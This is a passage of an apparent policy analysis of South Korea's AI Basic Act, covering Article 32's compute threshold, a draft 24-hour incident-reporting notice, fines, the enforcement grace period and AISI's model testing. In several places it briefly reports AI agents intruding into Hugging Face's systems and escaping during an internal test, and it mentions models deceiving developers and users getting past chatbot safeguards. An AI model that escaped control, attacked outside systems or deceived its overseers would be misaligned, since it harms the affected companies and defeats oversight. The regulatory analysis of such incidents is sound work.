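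AISI has the expertise to judge whether a model meets the risk condition, but its director told 김 that it does not license or block releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. AISI may have little evidence to supply if it doesn't have access to a model.

A company could argue in several ways that its model falls outside the class. In January 2026, for example, xAI could have said that Grok-3 was no longer the most advanced technology because Grok 4 had replaced it. This argument works if the condition compares models with each other. It is weaker if the condition refers to a model's methods, since a new model often uses much the same methods as the one before.

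A developer could also argue that its model falls outside the test because it has too few customers to cause "broad" effects, but this argument is weak. The number of people a model can harm depends on what it can do as well as on how many people use it. If a developer sold a powerful hacking model to only 50 vetted security firms, one careless or dishonest customer could still use it to attack a hospital network or a power grid.

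The list of threatened interests is ambiguous too. In ZDNet Korea's wording, it covers effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights, joined in Korean by dots that can mean either "and" or "or". A company might read the dots as "and" and argue that its model threatens only privacy, so it meets just one of the three parts. A court would probably reject that reading because it would remove much of the condition's content, but putting the test in a binding text has not resolved the ambiguity. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) quotes a Hanyang University law professor on the similar phrase "significant effect" in the definition of high-impact AI, who says that the answer can change with one's point of view.

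A developer could most practically avoid the duty by keeping its largest model out of the Korean market and selling a smaller one trained separately. Epoch thinks the "mini" versions of OpenAI's reasoning models probably took less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, although the larger versions are much more capable. If the ministry counted only the small model's own training, that model would fall outside Article 32, however much it had learned from the large one.

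By late 2026, however, the leading developers would have struggled to argue that their best models failed the two conditions. They advertise these models as the most capable available, and California requires the developers of large ones to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that tells California it is guarding against mass-casualty attacks can't easily tell South Korea that its model raises no serious concern. Governments have also begun to treat such models as dangerous or strategic goods. Nam reports that Ha cited an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. In September, *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"* (박, 2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a model that people were citing as the first artificial general intelligence. The main information missing from the public evidence on such models is the number of operations used to train them.

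### Whether the duty is empty

The claim that Article 32 binds no one is based on the ministry's statement in January. Some lawmakers seem to share this view. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed that the state designate high-risk models. They argued that the Act contained only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacked adequate safety management for high-risk models, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Article 32 already imposed a safety duty on the most heavily trained systems, so the sponsors either overlooked it or thought it too weak to mention.

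Companies' questions are weak evidence for the same conclusion. 조 reports that the support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, of which 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned high-impact AI. That leaves at most 132 for everything else, including Article 32. The evidence is weak because a duty aimed at a handful of developers would produce few enquiries anyway, and those developers have their own lawyers.

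ITIF makes nearly the opposite complaint, that compute thresholds and similar rules add to companies' paperwork without making them more accountable. The two criticisms cannot both be true, because if no company is covered, none would have this paperwork.

The charge is legally wrong. The duty applies as soon as a system meets the three conditions, whether or not the ministry has identified the system. The grace period postpones the penalties but leaves the obligations in place, as Lee writes of the Act in general. The charge is stronger in practice, because a duty that the regulator believes applies to nobody will not change much, and a developer that read the ministry's January statement had little reason to prepare a submission.

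The narrower charge that the duty binds only foreign firms is true in effect. The models known or likely to be above 10<sup>26</sup> are American, and the International Trade Administration tells American companies to check their obligations before they launch large-scale advanced AI in Korea. But the threshold is the same for everyone, and Korean developers fall below it because they have trained much smaller models. The government does not want to slow them down. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that a leading country's decision to adjust its speed was quite different from a decision to slow down by a country still catching up, and called for "brakes" that work alongside a firm foot on the accelerator, as 박 reports. A rule that does not affect the domestic industry until it catches up fits that policy well.

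Defenders reply that the duty was written for future systems. Jie reports that deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters the Act was a starting point and had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". There is a good case for having the rule ready before the systems arrive. A developer planning a large training run in 2027 can account for the duty from the start, and the Assembly does not have to write a law during a crisis.

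Epoch's projections support the defenders on the overall trend. The middle scenario has 235 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2030, and Epoch warns that a regulator would have to handle a large number of models or raise its threshold. The Korean technology condition could help limit the number of models covered. In the same scenario, only about 11 of the models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. If the ministry interpreted "most advanced" in roughly that way, the class would stay at about a dozen new models a year.

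At least one model had passed the threshold seven months before the ministry published its first draft of the decree, which weakens the defence that the rule was written for future systems. The ministry still believed in January 2026 that no model qualified. A rule written for future systems needs some way to detect when they arrive. The EU's notification rule provides one, but Article 32 has no equivalent.

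## The review of the Act and the draft incident-reporting rules, March to November 2026

In March 2026, about two months after the AI Basic Act took effect, MSIT set up a working group to find parts of the Act that needed changing. By August the ministry was also consulting on the notice that Article 32 requires it to issue. The notice would give covered developers their first binding instructions. The two projects overlapped awkwardly because the working group could recommend changing the duty that the notice would implement.

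### The working group

The AI Basic Act Improvement Working Group has more than 40 experts, recommended by academic organisations, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee, according to Digital Today. They work in three subcommittees, one for academia and the legal system, one for industry and one for civil society, and combine their results in plenary meetings. MSIT planned to identify problems in the first half of 2026 and work out solutions in the second.

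In a news report for MLex, *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, Lee (2026) described the review as early. The ministry explained its consultations on the Act and the decree had produced opinions it could not act on without more agreement among those affected, or amendments to the Act or the decree.

The software trade association BSA, which sits on the working group, expected the group to consider three questions about Article 32: whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion, whether the duty should apply to AI models or AI systems, and who should bear it. BSA has an interest in all three, and the ministry may have had other questions in mind.

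The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 did not change Article 32. Shin & Kim list changes on public procurement, help for people who have difficulty using AI, start-up funding and research institutes. Lawmakers introduced nine new amendment bills in the six weeks to 3 August, by 안's count, without waiting for the working group. One of them, by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues, would require operators to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting agents to outside systems. Those are sensible precautions for a developer of high-performance AI, but 안's summary of the bill mentions no compute threshold.

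### What the draft notice would add

The draft is called the Notice on Methods for Implementing the AI Safety Assurance Obligation. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the draft's main definitions, rules on scope and timetable for reporting incidents. BSA chose which provisions to describe as a critic of the draft, which it wants the ministry to delay.

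Article 2 of the draft defines risk as the likelihood of an infringement of a person's life, body or fundamental rights, and the severity of the potential harm. The Korean version of BSA's comments includes the phrase "across the AI lifecycle", which the English version omits. The phrase matters because the September 2025 draft had tied risk to the use of an AI system, which did not easily cover dangers that arise before release. Under the new definition, a developer would clearly have to consider the theft of a half-trained model.

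Under the same article, a safety incident happens when a malfunction of the AI, or something similar, causes a risk to become real or seriously harms public safety. The Act left open whether a near miss counts as a safety accident, and under this definition it does not. For example, if a user found a way to get nerve agent instructions from a chatbot and the developer blocked the method before anyone used the instructions, the developer would have no incident to report, even though it had learned something important about its safeguards.

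Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. A chatbot that answers a malicious question has failed in one sense, because its developer trained it to refuse. But a model that writes working attack code for a customer who lied about being a security tester may have functioned as designed. The ministry could make clear that misuse is covered by adding it to the listed causes.

The word "serious" appears only in the part of the definition about public safety. Read literally, the definition would cover any infringement of a fundamental right through a malfunction, even a chatbot revealing one person's telephone number. BSA says it is clear that an incident must meet a high threshold of severity, but then inconsistently warns that companies might have to report inaccurate output. The warning fits the wording better, although most inaccurate answers don't infringe anyone's rights.

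Article 3 of the draft places the duty on the developer of a covered AI and on any operator whose "substantial modification" turns an AI into a covered one. It counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning" towards the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. An operator may leave out computation that "made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities".

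These rules answer some of the questions that the Act left open. The count includes fine-tuning, and it does not restart when a second company continues the training. If it did, a modification could bring a model over the threshold only by using 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself. The exclusion probably lets a developer ignore operations that it repeated only to save memory, because they did not improve the model. It is less clear whether the exclusion also covers a week of training that the developer discarded after a fault, and BSA reasonably objects that neither "substantial modification" nor "substantial contribution" is defined.

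Article 32(3) of the Act lets the minister decide how operators comply, but not which operators have the duty, so Article 3 of the draft appears to exceed the minister's authority. In practice, the draft article narrows the Act's wording, and companies have little reason to challenge it because it exempts most of them from the duty.

The incident reports are more open to challenge, because the Act requires operators to submit the results of their safety work, and a notification sent within a day of an incident contains hardly any results. The ministry could answer that responding to incidents is one of the two tasks in Article 32, so a report on the response counts as a report of results. That argument is stronger for the final report than for the first notification.

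### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 draft

The ministry first published a draft safety notice in September 2025, and that draft included the submission timetable described earlier. Baker Botts reports that under the 2025 package as a whole, operators were also expected to define severity levels, stop or roll back a problematic release, notify users, and file initial and follow-up reports.

The earlier draft had therefore already proposed reporting in stages, but the August 2026 draft cut the time a developer would have to report a serious incident from seven days to 24 hours. BSA's comments do not discuss the other deadlines from 2025, so the ministry may have kept them. The later draft's Korean title calls it a proposal to enact a notice, not to amend one, which confirms that the 2025 version never took effect.

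### Three reports in about two weeks

Article 8(3) of the draft requires the operator to file three reports on each incident. The first, due within 24 hours of the operator becoming aware of the incident, states that it has happened. The second covers the initial response and is due within seven days, and the third covers the results and is due within 15 days. The Korean version of BSA's comments counts both of these periods from the date of the first report, although the English version could be read as counting the 15 days from the second.

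If a developer learns at 10 a.m. on Monday 5 October that a fault in its model has disclosed patients' medical records, it must notify MSIT by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. If it does so on Tuesday, the second report is due on 13 October and the last on 21 October. The last report must give the cause of the incident, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures (including how the developer removed any remaining risk) and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

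A developer that notifies the ministry on Monday afternoon has one day less to meet both later deadlines, because they run from the first report. One day gives developers little reason to wait, but the ministry could easily avoid the problem by counting every deadline from when the developer learns of the incident.

BSA asks whether a company becomes "aware" of an incident, starting the 24 hours, when it first suspects one, when it reasonably believes that one has occurred, or when it has confirmed it. These moments can be days apart. After Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. If awareness means confirmation, the 24 hours would start at the end of those four days.

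BSA prefers that companies report only after confirming an incident. This would spare the ministry many false alarms, but it would also let a company delay its report by prolonging its investigation. Reasonable belief is a better test. A company with good evidence of harm can send a short notice and correct it in the later reports, which exist for that purpose.

### Deadlines abroad

BSA argues that the 24-hour deadline is inconsistent with rules in the EU and California. It cites Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten days where someone may have died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, the EU's counterpart to high-impact AI. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay".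 The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports.

| | First report due | Events covered | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 draft | 7 days | Serious incidents | Never adopted |
| South Korea, 2026 draft | 24 hours from awareness | Realised risk to life, body or fundamental rights; serious harm to public safety | Draft |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents | Duty in force; deadlines in a voluntary code |
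| California | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | In force |
| New York | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The New York deadline comes from ZDNet Korea.

The Korean draft's general deadline of 24 hours is the shortest of the four jurisdictions. California also sets a 24-hour deadline, but only while people are still in danger. If a model's failure killed someone and the danger had passed, the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and 24 hours under the Korean draft.

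The Korean draft would require faster reports than California does, but it appears to miss some events that California covers. One is a model deceiving its developer, which can be a critical safety incident in California even when it harms nobody, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. For a regulator worried about losing control of AI, reports of such deception may be the most useful.

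The Korean draft also sets an unusual deadline for the final report, which is due within 15 days of the first report even if the incident is unresolved. The EU's code gives a developer until 60 days after it has resolved the incident.

### When two companies train one model

To illustrate the rule on substantial modification, suppose an American developer trains a language model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and publishes its parameters for anyone to download. A Korean company downloads the model, trains it further with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, mostly on scientific papers, and sells access to the result. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is over the threshold. Assume the finished model also meets the decree's conditions on technology and risk.

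The American developer has no duty under Article 32 because its own model is below the threshold. If the Korean company's training counts as a substantial modification, that company alone must identify, assess and reduce risks across the lifecycle, run the incident system, submit the results and, under the draft rules, report incidents within 24 hours. The lifecycle includes the American developer's training run, in which the Korean company took no part.

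BSA objects that the company with the least information about how the model was developed would bear the full burden of documenting it. Downloading a model's parameters does not give a company the training data, the results of earlier safety tests or a list of known weaknesses. The objection is fair for documentation but weaker for risk assessment, because the main evidence about a large language model's dangerous abilities comes from testing its behaviour, and the Korean company can test the finished model as thoroughly as anyone.

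BSA would limit the Korean company's duty to the risks from its own modification. This is hard to apply when the two stages of training interact. For example, the original model might be good at chemistry but poor at planning experiments, and training on the scientific papers might add the missing skill. The danger would then come from the two companies' training combined. If the Korean company were responsible only for what it added, nobody would have a duty to assess the whole model, even though it would be among the most heavily trained in the world.

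A better division of responsibility would make the Korean company responsible for testing and monitoring the whole finished model, but not for explaining the American developer's decisions. The Korean company could record what it requested from the developer and what it received.

BSA also fears that routine fine-tuning could trigger the duty, but fine-tuning almost never adds enough computation to do so. Fine-tuning a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. It would take more than 33,000 such runs to bring the American model from 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to the threshold. Fine-tuning a model that is already covered does not transfer the duty to the company doing the fine-tuning either, since the draft, as BSA describes it, applies to operators that bring an uncovered AI into the class.

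| First company's training | Second company's training | Total | Who has the duty under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Second company, if the modification is substantial |
| 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Just over 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Neither |
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Just over 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | First company |

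All three rows assume that the finished model meets the other two conditions. At the prices used earlier, the Korean company's further training in the first row would cost about $42 million, so a small start-up is unlikely to fall under the rule unexpectedly.

The duty could surprise a large Korean company, because the company needs to know how much computation the American developer used, and developers seldom publish that figure. If the true number were 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total would be 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the duty would not apply. Outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, so the notice should tell companies what to do when they cannot find the original figure.

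The ministry could define "substantial" using the rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. Under that rule, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. The share in the example is 37.5 per cent, slightly above that threshold. A fixed fraction is crude, but a company can calculate its share before it starts training.

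Without a rule on modification, developers could easily avoid the threshold. A group could have one subsidiary train a model to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another continue training it to a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and each would claim that its own share was below the threshold.

At a Seoul seminar on 16 November, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, raised the same problem as a question of liability. Jeong argued that the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between developers and the companies that operate services, and that lawmakers should consider cases where a model is sound when supplied but becomes defective through later training or updates. ZDNet Korea reports that Jeong also wanted companies to keep records from which investigators could reconstruct an accident. Such records would help the Korean company in the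 example show which stage of training caused a fault.

### Models or systems

BSA asks the ministry to confirm that the Article 32 duty applies to AI models, not AI systems. A model is the underlying technology, and a system combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use. One language model can be inside hundreds of translation apps and chatbots. If Article 32 treated each as a separate system, the same model might need hundreds of submissions, all with the same training compute figure.

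In December 2025 BSA had asked for the opposite for high-impact AI, wanting the duties to apply to systems rather than models. The two positions are consistent because whether AI is high-impact depends on how someone uses a product, while training compute is a property of the model.

But some of the risks Article 32 covers depend on the system. The same model is more dangerous if it can run programs and send messages than if it can only answer questions. A developer that assessed the bare model once, and then connected it to a company's computers, would have missed the more important assessment. The Act also refers to AI systems, and a notice cannot change that wording. The ministry can, however, accept a single submission for each model and require an update whenever the developer gives the model significant new tools. This would remove the duplication BSA complains about without excluding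 the risks that come from tools.

The trade association CCIA had made much the same request about the 2025 decree, asking for duties to be divided by role. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill in the Assembly takes this approach to labelling AI-generated content. Developers would add a machine-readable mark, and service companies would add one that users can see. If incident reporting were divided similarly, the service company would tell the developer what its customers report, and the developer would tell the ministry.

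### Whether the ministry should wait

BSA mainly asks MSIT to postpone the notice until the working group has finished and the ministry has settled any amendments to the Act. Otherwise, companies would prepare documents and reporting procedures for rules that might soon change. The notice would add to the Act, the decree and the guidelines without explaining how it relates to the guidelines. It would also assume answers to questions about models, systems and responsibility that the working group had not yet answered.

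The last of these arguments is the strongest. It would be wasteful to adopt a binding rule on who should bear the duty while a review of that question is still under way. The complaint about layers is much weaker, because the Act itself requires this notice. BSA has also asked for delay before. In December 2025 it urged the ministry to suspend all the Act's requirements for companies, Articles 31 to 36, before they had taken effect.

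By August the duty had been in force for seven months. Waiting for the working group could mean waiting for its proposals, then for a bill, and then for the Assembly to vote on it. Meanwhile, a covered developer would have a legal duty but no binding method or deadline for meeting it, the kind of uncertainty companies usually complain about. If the Act changes later, the ministry can amend a notice without an Assembly vote.

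The timing also favours companies more than BSA admits. MSIT will generally defer fines during a grace period of at least a year, as part of what the International Trade Administration calls a "minimum regulation" approach. A notice adopted during that period would let developers practise reporting with little risk of being fined for mistakes. The companies concerned are few and rich, and those that operate in Europe and California already have incident teams.

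Reporting an incident within 24 hours is useful because other people may be in danger. If someone has used a prompt to get past one developer's safeguards and cause harm, the same prompt may work on a competitor's model. The ministry could warn the competitor if it heard within a day, but after 15 days it probably couldn't help. Korean companies already have 24 hours to report a cyber intrusion under the country's network law. However, the ministry has not shown that it would use the reports to warn other developers, and BSA's account of the draft mentions no duty to warn anyone.

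BSA's complaint about the burden of the first report is not very persuasive, because the detailed contents it lists belong to the final report and the first can presumably be short. BSA also fears that a developer would be liable for an incident it never heard about in another company's product. This seems exaggerated, since the 24-hour period starts only when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The notice could state this explicitly.

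The 15-day limit for the final report is harder to defend. Finding out why a large language model behaved as it did can take months, and sometimes nobody finds out. A developer who must name a cause within 15 days may name the wrong one. BSA would replace the limit with "as soon as practicable", which is too loose. The ministry could instead keep the 15-day limit for an interim report and allow more time to identify the cause.

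BSA also wants the notice to list the harms that count, such as death, serious physical injury and major property damage. A list would make the duty much easier to follow, but this one would omit serious violations of rights, so the leak of medical records in the earlier example might go unreported. The decree expressly includes fundamental rights in the test for high-performance AI, and the EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of the laws that protect them. The ministry could add large leaks of personal data to BSA's list and still exclude the single telephone number.

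BSA also warns that if every realised risk must be reported, companies will assess fewer risks in order to report less. Under the draft's wording, however, a developer would still have to report harm from a danger it had left off its own list, because whether an event is an incident depends on the notice's definition of risk.

BSA asks that companies be free to use their existing incident procedures, such as those based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035, to deal with remaining risk and prevent recurrence. The ministry would give up almost nothing by agreeing. Many AI incidents are also security incidents, and the same staff will handle them. Developers would still need to add procedures for failures that involve no intruder, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

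### Other voices on the Act

BSA's filing covers Article 32 in detail, but most of the other proposals in the autumn were about the rest of the Act. On 29 October, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) reported that the Federation of Korean Industries had proposed 19 changes. The federation objected that AI used only within a company faces the same rules as a service for outside customers.

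At the November seminar, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said that a bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that the Act does not apply to it because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Kang did not say that this reading was correct, but wanted the law to rule it out, because applicants who do not know that AI assessed them cannot challenge the result.

Both were talking mainly about ordinary business uses, but whether the Act covers in-house AI also matters for Article 32. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. If lawmakers exempted in-house AI without an exception for high-performance AI, developers could argue that the Act did not cover their most advanced models before release, when some of the most serious accidents can happen.

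Civic groups can use a subcommittee in the working group to argue against industry's position. They would have good grounds to object that near misses go unreported under the notice and that Article 32 does not require the ministry to publish what developers tell it.

### Where the notice stood in November

There is no sign that MSIT had adopted the notice by the end of November 2026. ZDNet Korea's account of Article 32 on 14 November relies on the Act and the decree. It gives New York's 72-hour deadline but no Korean one, which would be a strange omission if a 24-hour rule had been in force.

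On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted the principle that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before they propose new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Defence and security, which the Act exempts, will get separate legislation. Electronic Times reported the same day that Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chairman, said the AI Basic Act would be at the centre and the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public. Ten days later, a ZDNet Korea headline quoted the government as promising to improve the Act to support business innovation.

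These statements make an amendment to the Act more likely, and their tone suggests it would reduce companies' duties more than add to them. They leave open whether Article 32 will keep its compute threshold and who will bear the duty. The emphasis on predictability could even be a reason to adopt the notice soon, since a developer can plan for a strict deadline more easily than for an unknown one.

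In October MSIT convened a separate group of about 25 people from Korean and foreign AI companies, public bodies and research to help write a national plan for AI safety. 김 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*, reports that the plan was due in December. The draft notice depended on the work of both this group and the one reviewing the Act.

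## Supervision and enforcement in the first year

MSIT can fine a developer over Article 32 only after the developer disobeys an order to stop or correct a breach. The ministry also announced that it would open almost no investigations in the Act's first year.

### From suspicion to fine

When the ministry discovers or suspects a breach, or someone reports one, Article 40 lets it demand documents and send officials to the company's offices. If they find a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

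Companies were worried about these powers well before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported in April 2025 that industry feared investigations over matters such as a missing watermark. The government promised to put exceptions in the decree, and companies replied that the exceptions needed clear criteria.

Labels are more likely than Article 32 to prompt a large number of complaints, because anyone can see that a picture has no label, while few people outside a company can tell that it never tested its model for help with nerve agents. An employee is the most likely person to report that failure. California's frontier AI law protects employees who do so, but no article heading in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list for the Korean Act mentions whistleblowers.

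Bae, Kim & Lee list three grounds for fines under Article 43: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and failing to comply with a corrective order. Only Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection. None of these lists includes a breach of Article 32. They also omit breaches of the duties for high-impact AI, and Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) explains that a company breaking those duties faces a fine only if it then ignores a formal order.

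Suppose a developer with a covered model has submitted nothing by March 2027, after the first year of the grace period, and a former employee reports this. The ministry asks for the risk assessment, learns that there isn't one, and orders the developer to carry one out and submit the results by 1 June. The order gives the developer a deadline, which neither the Act nor any adopted notice does. The developer faces a fine, of up to 30 million won, only if it ignores the order, even though it may have offered an unassessed model for a year.

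The maximum fine is one seven-thousandth of the estimated cost of training a model at the threshold, so it can influence a large developer only through bad publicity. Many developers care about that, particularly if they sell to Korean banks or public bodies, but the publicity would come from the order as much as from the fine.

Cooley writes that the ministry can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. A suspension would hurt a developer much more than a fine. A chatbot that earns 10 billion won a year in Korea takes in about 27 million won a day, so by the second day a suspension would cost its developer more than the maximum fine.

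The ministry can order a company to stop a breach, but this power probably doesn't let it stop a developer from offering a model that hasn't been assessed under Article 32. The Act doesn't make the assessment a condition of release, so offering an unassessed model is not in itself a breach. A developer could argue that the remedy for a missing assessment is to do the assessment. The ministry would have a better case against a developer that knew of a serious risk and had done nothing to reduce it, because that failure would continue for as long as the service ran.

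The small fine is the only penalty for disobeying even a valid suspension order. The developer of the chatbot could keep the service running, earn 27 million won a day and pay a fine of 30 million. The ministry could presumably issue a new order and fine the company again, but it would have to do so almost daily to remove the profit. For AI agents, Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure layer. If a developer refused to act, a regulator could then order the company that runs the computers to interrupt the agent.

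### Reaching developers abroad

The models known or likely to exceed the compute threshold are American, so enforcing Article 32 means dealing with foreign companies. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korea, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The domestic representative is meant to make this enforceable.

According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign operator with no address or business office in Korea needs a representative if it meets any one of these tests:

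- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

Most developers that can afford to train a covered model will pass the second test easily. The exceptions could be a young laboratory funded by investors or a company that gives its model away. If people in Korea download a model's parameters and run them on their own computers, the developer earns nothing from them and may not know how many there are.

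A smaller company needs a representative in Korea only after a fine for disobeying an order or, in Park's broader description, after any fine under the Act. Either reading is awkward, because the ministry has to investigate a foreign company, send it an order and fine it before the company must name anyone in Korea to receive the ministry's letters. While the ministry defers fines, this test is very unlikely to apply to any company.

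According to Shin & Kim, the representative has three tasks: submitting the safety results for high-performance AI, asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI, and supporting the measures required for high-impact AI. Cooley calls the representative legally responsible for answering government inquiries. Under Article 36, a representative's breach of the Act in these tasks counts as the developer's own, so the developer remains liable even if a Korean law firm represents it.

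These tasks do not require the representative to understand the model. If an official asks why the tests covered English better than Korean, the representative will have to forward the question to the developer in California and wait for an answer. The ministry gains a contact in Korea, but the engineers, test data and records of the model's behavior stay abroad.

Under the Act, a foreign developer can be fined immediately for failing to appoint a domestic representative, but one that fails to look for catastrophic risks must first be ordered to do so. This makes some sense because the ministry can't easily send an order to a company it can't reach, but both fines have the same maximum.

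Incidents abroad are even harder to investigate. AISI's director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 in November 2026 that the country needs procedures for obtaining information and investigating when an accident overseas harms users in Korea. Kim wants investigators to have logs of the instructions an AI received and what it did, because without them nobody can tell whether the user or the AI was at fault. Article 40 lets the ministry demand documents only from operators covered by the Act, and a developer can hand over logs only if it kept them.

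Politics may also restrain the ministry. Park writes that the government carefully considered the views of American technology companies, mindful of the alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and Korea's need for American technology. The first order under Article 32 would almost certainly go to an American company.

### The grace period

The grace period came out of a failed attempt to delay the Act. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker and former scientist, proposed postponing its enforcement for three years. Park reports that the bill got too little support in committee and that in July the ministry denied having decided on a postponement. According to Asia Business Daily, Hwang cited ITIF's criticism of the Act at a parliamentary audit that October and called instead for a period in which companies could correct a breach before being fined. The Act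 already worked in much this way for Article 32, because the order comes before the fine.

In September 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT planned a grace period for fines but had not settled its length. In November, it promised at least one year, still only for fines. By the time the Act took effect, the grace period also covered investigations and, according to Shin & Kim, corrective orders.

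Deferring investigations made far more difference than deferring fines. A developer can easily afford a fine of 30 million won, but an investigation could force it to show officials its risk assessment for the first time, and an order could make it write one. Without investigations, the ministry is also less likely to learn what developers are doing, which it needs to know to write a workable notice.

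The ministry will still investigate in exceptional cases that cause serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. This exception suits the rest of the Act better than it suits Article 32. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, officials can investigate and have the tool corrected. Article 32 is meant to prevent rare and very large harms, and an investigation that begins after people have died is too late for that. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 killed nobody, so a similar incident affecting a Korean company might not have qualified for an investigation.

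The words "such as" give the ministry some discretion. It could treat clear evidence that a chatbot gives out nerve agent instructions as a serious social issue before anyone uses the instructions. But both of its published examples are harms that have already happened, and a developer could fairly complain if the ministry departed from them without notice.

The ministry said the grace period would last "at least" one year and did not set an end date, so it can end no earlier than 22 January 2027. Cooley gives the length as one year, without the "at least".

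The government argues that companies need time to prepare and that immediate penalties would cause confusion. Park cites a survey report that supports this for Korean start-ups, which said they were unaware of the Act's requirements and unprepared for them. A small company that has just learned it must label AI-generated images deserves a warning before a fine.

By contrast, four civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, published a statement the day after the Act took effect, criticizing its implementation in the title for ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. In September 2025, the National Human Rights Commission had objected to proposals to postpone the Act's regulatory provisions. The duties were not postponed, but leaving them unenforced for a year gives the public little more protection than postponing them would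 have.

The government's case for leniency is persuasive for small companies but weak for the developers that Article 32 covers, which are rich and employ their own safety teams. The ministry had not adopted the notice telling these developers how to comply, which is a better argument for leniency, but the ministry is responsible for that delay. It could also have limited the grace period to fines, as it first proposed, while continuing to ask developers for their assessments.

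### Whether the state can check a submission

A risk assessment is useful to a regulator only if someone can check whether it is true. In South Korea, AISI would be the natural body to do this. It opened on 27 November 2024 and has a legal basis in Article 12 of the Act. According to Park, the ministry also asked it to prepare the safety guidelines for Article 32, so its staff know what a good submission should contain.

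The institute has helped to evaluate the models in the national foundation model project, as well as AI for the messaging company Kakao and the National Assembly before they put it to use. It also worked with a Singaporean research institute on tests for AI agents. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, a report on a visit to its offices, describes tests of the latest Korean and foreign models for cyberattack skills, risks to national security and autonomous behaviour.

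Anyone can question a chatbot that is already on the market, but the institute still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. Kim told 김 that companies do not give evaluators access just because evaluators want it. Kim hopes to secure access through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

The institute could still check some claims from outside. In the earlier example of a foreign chatbot, the company reported that with both its Korean safety training and its filter, about one in every 20,000 requests for nerve agent instructions succeeded. Without the Korean training, about one in 2,000 would succeed. If the institute sent the chatbot 10,000 such requests in Korean, it would expect about five to succeed if the company had skipped the training, but probably none if the submission was accurate. Kim points out that the same AI can perform differently on safety tests in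 Korean and English, so foreign regulators are unlikely to make this check.

The ministry cannot check other claims this way. The public chatbot gives no reliable evidence of how many operations its training took, whether anyone stole a copy of its parameters, or how it behaved in internal tests. Testers can also use the model only with its filters on, so they cannot judge how dangerous it would be if a thief removed them. To check these claims, the ministry needs the developer's records. Article 40 lets it demand them only if it suspects a breach or receives a report of one, and a submission that looks complete gives it little reason for suspicion.

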